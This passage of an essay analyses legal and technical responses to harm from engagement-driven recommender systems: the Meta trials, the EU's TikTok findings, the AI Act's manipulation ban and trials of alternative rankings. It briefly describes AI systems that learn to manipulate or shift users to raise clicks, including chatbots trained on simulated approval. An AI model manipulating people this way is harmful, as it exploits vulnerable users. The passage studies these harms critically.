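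A Google spokesman replied that the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform and not a social media site. There are better reasons for caution about the verdict. The jury decided only that two products had probably harmed one woman, which is not a finding about the population, and the verdict doesn't separate ranking from the other features of an app. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) also takes the long deliberations as a sign of how hard it is to say how much of a young person's distress is due to social media.

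The case matters more for what may follow than for the damages. It was a bellwether trial, which courts and lawyers use to judge how similar claims might turn out, and the companies face thousands of them. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) contrasts the $6 million in damages with each company's annual capital spending of over $100 billion. But a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

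### Harm to the public

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on behalf of the whole state, which brought the law closer to the idea of societal harm. The case had two parts, each with a different standard of fault.

In the first part, a jury decided whether Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, 75,000 is about two-fifths of Instagram's average monthly users aged 13–17 in the state. Meta was at fault for what it told people, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had intended the harm itself.

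The second part, before Judge Bryan Biedscheid alone, concerned public nuisance, an old legal category that covers blocked roads, polluted rivers and smoking rubbish dumps. The judge's reasoning and orders are in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to those who "knowingly" create or maintain a nuisance, but the state's common-law rule, made by judges, doesn't require knowledge. Both require an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

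Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. He wrote that its platforms create a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. The purpose he names is engagement, and the damage results from pursuing it. A company can therefore be liable for a nuisance when pursuing its objective causes harm, even if it did not plan to cause any.

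Meta's lawyers first suggested the comparison that runs through the ruling. To limit what the judge could order, they argued that if a factory pollutes a town, a court may order it to stop the emissions and repair the existing damage, but may not demolish the factory or take over its production. The judge accepted the comparison and also used it to explain Meta's liability, an irony that IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. In this comparison, Meta's platforms are the factory, posts and advertisements are its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children are the pollution. The comparison fits the mechanism of neglect well, and it doesn't require anything in the factory to count as an agent.

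Meta replied that its platforms are private services, so they could not interfere with a public right, such as access to clean water. Biedscheid answered that the harm spreads to schools, hospitals and the police, which everyone pays for and relies on. An assistant headteacher described a girl who stayed in the toilets instead of going to class because somebody was exploiting her online. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in hospital corridors while waiting for beds.

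### What Meta knew

Although the common-law rule did not require knowledge, the ruling contains a good deal of evidence of it, mostly from Meta's own research.

| Date | Internal document | What it reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Report on app features | Autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications were "addictive-like". |
| June 2019 | Study of inappropriate contact with children | 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. |
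| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals" | Teenagers' immature brains make them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. |
| October 2020 | Staff chat | The "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. |
| August 2022 | "Late Night Use" | 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use. |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being" | Engagement had an especially strong influence on ranking for teenagers. |

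The figures on groomers are some of the clearest evidence that a deployed recommender harmed people without its maker planning it. The system matched accounts by interest, and Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer, testified that "if your interest is little girls", it was very good at finding them. The groomers had a plan, but as far as the evidence shows, Meta had only an objective that did not distinguish their interest from any other. By 2019, Meta had a study describing the result.

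The evidence on mental health is weaker. The judge relied on Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, who analysed a 2023 survey of pupils and concluded that one child in ten aged 11–17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but this can't fully rule out the possibility that unhappy teenagers use social media more, which was Odgers's objection to Haidt. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's ranking.

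Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes these problems. Biedscheid called their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including doctors' experience. Each approach is reasonable in its own setting. A civil court has to decide what is more likely than not and can't wait for better experiments, but the experiments are still better evidence than the judgment on whether the third premise is true.

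Biedscheid also accepted that other companies had contributed. YouTube and TikTok each have more daily users among American teenagers than Instagram, and criminals who blackmail children with intimate images mostly use Snapchat. Under the rule he applied, Meta was liable if it had contributed substantially, just as a Californian court had held makers of lead paint liable for a nuisance that several of them created.

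### What the judge ordered and what he left alone

The order of 6 August 2026 requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. The state's experts had proposed a fifteen-year programme. Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the amount further because other companies shared responsibility. He also ordered Meta to change its apps for users under 18 in New Mexico, for example by stopping most notifications at night and during school hours, hiding the number of likes by default, and limiting combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month.

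The judge refused to order changes to the "design and implementation of Meta's algorithms" as abatement relief, for three reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", so nobody could have measured whether Meta was complying. They would have interfered too much with the business, like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. And they would probably have violated Section 230 and the First Amendment, because they would have changed how the platforms display other people's content.

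News reports gave much the same account. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) explains that the judge did not order Meta to change its algorithm and recommendations, because this would affect content. That is right about posts, but he did bar Meta from recommending accounts belonging to anyone under 18 to adults who are not already connected to those accounts. This limits what the recommender can show but leaves Meta to work out how to comply.

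The distinction makes some sense, because he thought recommendations that connect adults with adolescents did the most damage in cases of exploitation. He excluded WhatsApp from the order partly because it does not recommend people or content. But he also found that content recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and lead users into rabbit holes, and for these he ordered only explanations. Meta must show new teenage users screens that describe rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm.

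The judge's treatment of Section 230 is hard to follow. He held that it did not protect Meta from liability because the state's claim concerned design, not users' posts, and he cited *Anderson* in support. Yet he thought it would probably prevent him from ordering a different ranking. Under *Anderson*'s reasoning, a platform's recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 would not protect them and the First Amendment would be the only obstacle to such an order. A higher court may have to settle which view is right.

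Meta has said that it will appeal, that it works hard to keep people safe, and that it will keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts". PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the company has no deadline for making the changes. KANW (2026) reports that Torrez welcomed the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit his office's ability to protect children. He may easily find allies, since *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that more than 40 states and 1,300 school districts had filed nuisance suits against social media companies by then.

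### A duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year and before major changes, the *systemic risks* that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include foreseeable damage to elections, public debate, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the recommender contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them.

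A platform can break these rules by failing to look for possible harm, even if it has harmed no one. The European Commission, which enforces them, doesn't have to show that the company wanted or foresaw a particular harm. To impose a fine, it must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it need not find that the company was at fault for any damage. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, even knowing that terrorists used the service was not enough for liability.

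The Commission has applied these articles to TikTok several times. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that the app's design was addictive, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In July it issued further preliminary findings on the protection of minors.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission turned to TikTok's ranking system. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender could create or worsen these risks and had not done enough to reduce them.

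TikTok already had some safeguards, such as mixing in other kinds of video and giving users a "not interested" button. The Commission concluded that the mixing did not greatly reduce how often similar videos appeared, and that the button might not change the feed because the algorithm gave viewing time priority over users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues had found a similar gap on Twitter between what the algorithm showed users and what they said they wanted.

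Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists the changes that the Commission has suggested. TikTok could give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. Biedscheid thought he could not order this kind of change at Meta. He could require only that the company explain rabbit holes to teenagers.

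TikTok rejects the findings. In a statement reproduced in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, it called some of the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see. The findings are preliminary. According to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, TikTok can now examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, while a board of national regulators gives its opinion. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This part of the investigation could also end in an agreement, since an earlier part, on advertising, ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok.

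Isola thinks the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The findings are less informative about whether such feeds cause widespread harm. The Commission has to show that TikTok neglected a foreseeable risk, which is easier than showing how many people the feed made ill.

### "The objective, or the effect"

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only systems that used subliminal techniques *in order to* distort behaviour. By adding "or the effect", legislators removed the need to prove that anyone had this aim.

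The ban is still narrow, because several other conditions have to hold:

- The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It must lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

The example of Alice's concert tickets would not meet the last condition, but a system that led people with gambling problems to lose their savings might meet all three. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. It too applies whether harmful distortion of their behaviour is the system's objective or its effect.

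The word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce a requirement of intention. If a technique has to be manipulative on purpose, it is unclear why a harmful effect should be enough. The Act's introductory text partly resolves this by saying that a provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission also accounts for systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having wanted them to. Williams and Carroll's chatbots, which learned from simulated approval to manipulate vulnerable users, are a good example.

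The ban would be harder to apply to an ordinary engagement ranking. The Commission would have to show that the ranking used a manipulative technique, rather than just selecting posts that people like, and that particular groups made harmful decisions because of it. Regulators do not have to prove a state of mind under the Act, but they still face most of the difficulty of proving causation, because they must compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. The third premise is so difficult for the same reason.

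### What each standard gains and loses

The earlier A/B test provides a way to compare these rules. The company kept model B because it got more clicks, without realising that the model got them by changing its users. Suppose the change also made many users ill. The answers below are simplified.

| Standard | While nobody at the company knows | After staff learn of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing assistance | Not liable | Not liable, unless the company is helping a wrongdoer |
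| Negligence | Liable if a careful company would have checked | Probably liable if it carries on |
| Common-law nuisance | Liable if it unreasonably interferes with a public right | Liable on the same condition |
| DSA | In breach if it is a very large platform that did not properly assess the risk | In breach if it does not take reasonable steps to reduce the risk |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In breach only if the technique is manipulative and the other conditions hold | In breach on the same conditions |

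A rule that depends on knowledge is hard to enforce, because the evidence is in the company's own files. Worse, it can discourage the company from finding out whether its product does harm. Suppose a feature earns $100 million and has a 50% chance of doing serious harm. A $1 million study would reveal whether it does, and the company would withdraw the feature if so. If the company must pay $300 million for the harm only when it knew about it, it expects to earn $100 million without the study and $49 million with it. If it must pay whether or not it knew, it expects to lose $50 million without the study and still earn $49 million with it.

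Liability for effects only partly solves this problem. Outsiders often cannot detect the harm without the company's data. New Mexico's case relied heavily on studies by Meta's own staff, and a company that had never done such research might have been harder to sue. A duty to assess risks, as in the DSA, addresses the problem more directly because failing to look is itself a breach. But a company may produce a long report that satisfies an auditor and changes nothing, so the duty's effectiveness depends heavily on whether regulators check the results, as the Commission did with TikTok's button.

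Liability for effects can also be unfair to a company that took every reasonable precaution. Nuisance law reduces this unfairness because its remedies are mainly forward-looking. Biedscheid's fund pays for treating present harm and preventing more of it, and he refused to make Meta pay for fifteen years. Restricting one company while its competitors keep the same features is harder to defend, as he acknowledged when he did not restrict autoplay or infinite scrolling. A regulator can apply one rule to a whole industry, which is a strong reason to impose such restrictions through regulation rather than lawsuits.

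Companies also need to know in advance what the law expects. Biedscheid rejected the state's requests about algorithms because nobody could measure compliance with them. A platform might object similarly to a requirement to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The DSA's procedure partly addresses this, since a company learns what the regulator objects to and can respond before it has to pay a fine. But the company may have run the feed for years before it gets this guidance.

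The danger to free expression depends less on the mental element than on the cheapest way for a company to protect itself. A company that can be held liable for helping the people who post will delete doubtful posts, as the Knight Institute feared in *Taamneh*. If a regulator objects to videos about eating disorders, the company may also hide videos in which people describe their recovery. Stopping the use of viewing time as a signal carries less of this risk, because the change applies to every subject and users can still get such videos by asking for them. An American court might still treat requiring this change as interference with the platform's own speech. The Supreme Court has not decided how much protection the First Amendment gives to a feed that responds only to its users' behaviour.

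## Changing what recommender systems optimise

If harm comes from a recommender's objective rather than a person's plan, punishment that leaves the objective unchanged will not remove it. Events in Myanmar partly support this. Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, yet in 2020 autoplay still accounted for most views of one of his videos. But the army's propagandists did plan harm, and a recommender can't promote posts that nobody has written, so punishing propagandists can still reduce harm. Punishment can also work indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for the harm its feed causes has a reason to change the feed.

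Well-intentioned changes can fail in the same way. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use with short videos of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users, and removed the bonus once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the campaign raised treated users' late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

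Their explanation is that the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system, still optimising for engagement, recommended more celebrity content. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign raised use. The claim that the algorithm's learning caused the increase is inferred from what it recommended afterwards, and the effect is surprisingly large for one extra video of under thirty seconds.

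### Adding to the score

The simplest remedy is to add another prediction to the ranking formula. A company asks a small sample of users whether they want more posts like the one they have just seen, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and gives a predicted yes its own weight. In the earlier example, post B outranked post A by 0.34 to 0.20 when a comment counted as much as ten likes. If 60% of users would ask for more posts like A and only 30% for more like B, post A moves back to the top once a predicted yes counts about half as much as a like.

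A recommender system that gives people what they ask for can still be bad for others. Milli and colleagues built a Twitter feed from users' stated preferences, and it kept most of the attacks on the reader's opponents.

A company could instead ask users how they are doing, for example with the World Health Organization's five-item well-being index, which covers how often someone has "felt cheerful and in good spirits". The answers reflect weeks of a person's life, so they reveal little about the effect of any single post. They are more useful for choosing between versions of a recommender, since engineers could reject a version that gets more clicks but lowers well-being. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations with reasonable reliability takes about 17,000 people using each version, a number that only large platforms can easily recruit.

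Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model estimates, from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The post's score is the lower of the two numbers. A post rated 5 for one party and 1 for the other therefore scores 1, while a post rated 3 for both scores 3, even though their averages are the same. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, rely on a similar idea.

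The effect of a bridging formula depends on which groups it is meant to bridge. In Myanmar, a formula that rewarded approval from two rival Buddhist factions could have promoted hatred of the Rohingya if both factions shared that hatred.

### A penalty for changing the user

Engineers can address Russell's mechanism directly by penalising the system for changing people. In the two-round example, two extreme items bring 1.2 expected clicks and two moderate ones bring 1.0. If engineers deduct 0.3 for shifting the user, the extreme path scores 0.9, so a system that plans ahead will choose the moderate path.

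A single deduction stops working if the system plans further ahead. Over four rounds, the extreme path brings 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.8 clicks and the moderate one brings 2.0, so the extreme path still scores higher after a deduction of 0.3. Deducting 0.3 for *every* later round in which the user remains shifted would work over any number of rounds. Each later round would then score 0.5, the same as on the moderate path, and the extreme path would stay 0.1 behind because of the first round.

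A penalty in the ranking model would not have stopped model B, which shifted users by mistake and then won its A/B test. The engineers would also have to include the penalty in the test. Subtracting 0.3 for each of model B's 100,000 users would reduce its score from 120,000 clicks to 90,000, so model A would win with 100,000.

Somebody has to choose the figure of 0.3. A manager whose bonus depends on clicks may find 0.1 more reasonable, but the extreme path would then still score higher, at 1.1 to 1.0. An outside body could set the figure, but it would need some way to check the company's measurement of the shift.

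That measurement is difficult because people also change for other reasons. Suppose users' chance of clicking on an extreme item rises from 40% to 80% during an election campaign. To find out how much of the rise is due to the feed, the company could keep a random group on moderate items and show both groups the same extreme item at the end. If 50% of the comparison group click on it, the feed accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points. This is an average, so the company could use it to penalise a ranking policy but not to identify which users the feed had changed.

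A recommender designed to avoid changing users for the worse would also need a standard for which changes are bad, since people also change when they discover opera or learn that smoking causes cancer. Carroll and colleagues avoided that decision in their simulation by taking users' initial and "natural" preferences as the standard. But the "natural" preferences come from a random feed, so if half the posts on the platform are hateful, those preferences will reflect that.

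### What the trials found

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five alternative rankings on real feeds. Its organisers chose three through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election, a browser extension altered what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group whose rankings were unchanged.

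| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankings |
| --- | --- |
| Index of affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Trust in people generally (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
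| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

The effect on polarisation is tiny and would move a typical person by about one percentile. Stray and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, and that a platform could run such a ranking indefinitely. They preregistered ten main outcomes, and that many tests at the usual significance threshold are quite likely to produce at least one false positive. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

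Two rankings individually had a significant effect on polarisation. One added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics. The other promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted those with insults or moral outrage. The ranking that favoured posts that both parties approved of had no clear effect, and neither did promoting constructive posts without demoting hostile ones. The trial was too small to show that any ranking was better than another, so it offers only weak support for bridging in particular.

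The organisers announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That is true of X, but Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on the other two platforms. He speculates that X had pushed its users so far towards infuriating posts that the new rankings were a relief. The organisers say they don't know the reason. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the group that saw added news and in a group that saw posts challenging stereotypes of each party. A company that cared only about how much people enjoyed its app might have rejected the ranking that reduced polarisation most.

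The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone. A platform could reach phones, which the extension could not. Less polarised people would also share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. These reasons are plausible, but writers could also learn to score well on the new formula without becoming more constructive. The team had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly picked out long comments; a platform that used it would have rewarded people for writing longer comments.

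That episode illustrates the standard objection to all these remedies, which is that every replacement for engagement is another proxy. Trials by companies also support this objection. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of them at Kuaishou, asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and trained the ranking partly on the answers. The question appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who saw it clicked, so the system had answers for fewer than one view in 10,000.

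In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%. So users reported more satisfaction and the company also benefited, at least for a week. But the survey question is only about the current video. Li and colleagues also defended the question by showing that satisfied viewers engage more than usual, whereas a survey is most valuable when its answers differ from what engagement would predict. They did not measure effects on society.

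*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data. The method improved results even when added to Li and colleagues' model. The "user satisfaction metrics" in the paper's seven-day test were retention, viewing time, likes and similar behaviour, so the test used engagement to judge an alternative to optimising for engagement.

A longer trial doesn't solve this problem if it uses the same measure. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest of a recommender trained to bring people back to content, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on return visits rose by 0.95–1.42%, but this doesn't show whether returning was good for anyone.

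The objection is right, but some proxies are still better than others. A formula that counts clicks and satisfaction will miss fewer harms than one that counts only clicks. A company can also keep one measure, such as a well-being survey, out of the ranking model's training and use it only as a check. The model is then less likely to learn to raise that number without making anyone better off.

### Leaving the choice to users

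Companies could avoid some of these decisions by letting users make them. Many platforms already let people hide posts, mute topics or reset their recommendations. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, cites a survey by its British counterpart in which only 26% of users had ever used such controls. Some users worried about missing what their friends were seeing, and others doubted that the controls worked. When researchers made a button for hiding posts easier to find, people hid more posts but blocked and reported less.

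*The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a more elaborate control, a tool that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Most people probably won't adjust 78 settings, but they might choose somebody else's ranking. The social network Bluesky lets them do this through custom feeds, which outsiders design and run. *Paper Skygest* (2026), about a feed that recommends academic papers, explains that Bluesky sends the feed's operator the user's identifier, and the operator returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky doesn't constrain the list. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building tools to offer their kind of ranking on Bluesky.

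Having many providers doesn't remove feedback loops. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) examines 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 Bluesky feeds. In 33% of the sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never returned before scored 0.061 lower for the same text, on a scale where first place counts as 1, second place as 1/2 and third place as 1/3. For a post in fourth place, that is a fall of one or two places. The audit can't rule out every other difference between the authors, but the pattern resembles the way popular accounts stay popular on centralised platforms.

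A more basic limit of letting users choose their feed, as a remedy for societal harm, is that it protects only the person who chooses. A better feed would not have protected a Rohingya family in 2017 if their neighbours had kept the old one, and some of those neighbours might have picked a provider that specialised in hateful content.

### Finding harm that nobody planned

Auditors need several kinds of evidence to investigate unplanned harm, because they can't search for a message ordering it, as they could with a plot.

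| Evidence | What it can reveal | An earlier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives and weights | Which responses the system rewards | Facebook counted a significant comment as 30 likes. |
| Experiments | What a change in the ranking causes | Removing predictions about reshares improved Facebook's measures of hate and misinformation. |
| Long-term outcomes | Effects that a short test misses | Model B lost in the first round and won over two. |
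| Records of warnings | Who knew, and what they did | Facebook staff heard in 2015 that the platform might contribute to a genocide. |

None of these is enough by itself. Facebook's weights don't show whether people were commenting on weddings or on politics. A list of recommendations can mislead because recommendations that tamper with users can look balanced, as they did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Averages can hide rare harms, so auditors also need to check complaints, police reports and similar records.

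*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three obstacles for outside researchers: they can't change a closed platform's systems, observe what users saw and did, or learn how the company configured and trained the software. Platforms constantly run large experiments but usually don't disclose them. The paper proposes using open networks such as Bluesky, where researchers can replace the ranking and watch the effects without asking permission. Such experiments are useful for testing remedies, but they don't reveal what Facebook's or TikTok's own formula is doing.

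Long-term evidence is scarce even where researchers have access to a recommender. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by a team that runs a news recommender for research, finds little or no published work on how users' experience of recommenders develops over time or how long a change takes to have an effect.

Records of warnings have a different weakness, which is that staff may stop writing memos if they expect an auditor to read them. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to log every ranking test, the harms it measured, and the reason for rejecting any fix. In Facebook's case, such a log would have included the rule that a fix must not materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

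The eSafety Commissioner asks for some of the same things. In its paper, eSafety calls on platforms to assess risks before harm occurs, to keep testing their recommenders, and to share their design choices, objectives and outcomes with users, regulators and researchers. It also suggests human review of content that is about to spread widely. It warns that European transparency rules have produced reports with inconsistent definitions, and it wants minimum standards for audit data. The paper is not binding, although eSafety can already compel some services to report on how they meet the government's safety expectations. The Australian government has also promised a digital duty of care, which would require platforms to take steps against foreseeable harm. Like the other measures, this duty would not depend on finding someone who intended the harm.

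The paper is less convincing on what platforms should optimise. It recommends measures such as the "authoritativeness or diversity of content", instead of or alongside engagement. In Myanmar, the official pages of the army's commander-in-chief might well have counted as authoritative. A government that decides which sources are authoritative can favour its own, and even an honest regulator may mistake agreement with its own views for quality. eSafety partly anticipates this in a footnote, which says that such decisions should involve consultation, public scrutiny and testing.

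A regulator can limit the danger by setting rules about what evidence a company must collect and leaving the ranking to the company. For instance, it could require a platform to measure whether its feed increases threats against minorities, without saying which newspapers should come first. Choosing what to measure still involves a judgement about which harms matter. Ranking by engagement also involves that judgement, but the company makes it and seldom has to defend it.

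### The cost of changing alone

A company that adopts these remedies may lose business to rivals that don't. In the two-round example, the planner gets a sixth fewer clicks when the penalty makes it choose moderate items. If advertising revenue follows clicks, managers will have trouble justifying the loss to shareholders, especially if users also leave for a more compelling app.

How much competition discourages a company from changing its rankings alone depends on the change. Facebook lost almost nothing when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and users spent more time on X under the new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Competition does not excuse a company from making such improvements, though it has to run tests to find them. On Facebook and Reddit, the new rankings reduced the time users spent by some amount, so a company adopting them alone would be at a disadvantage.

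The European Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, which would put TikTok at a disadvantage if Instagram and YouTube could go on using it. A rule that covers every competitor would remove most of that disadvantage. However, a general rule may not suit every platform, because the same rankings raised use on one platform and lowered it on two others. It would make more sense to require every large platform to test alternatives and publish the effects on harm and engagement, and then to demand specific changes where the tests support them.
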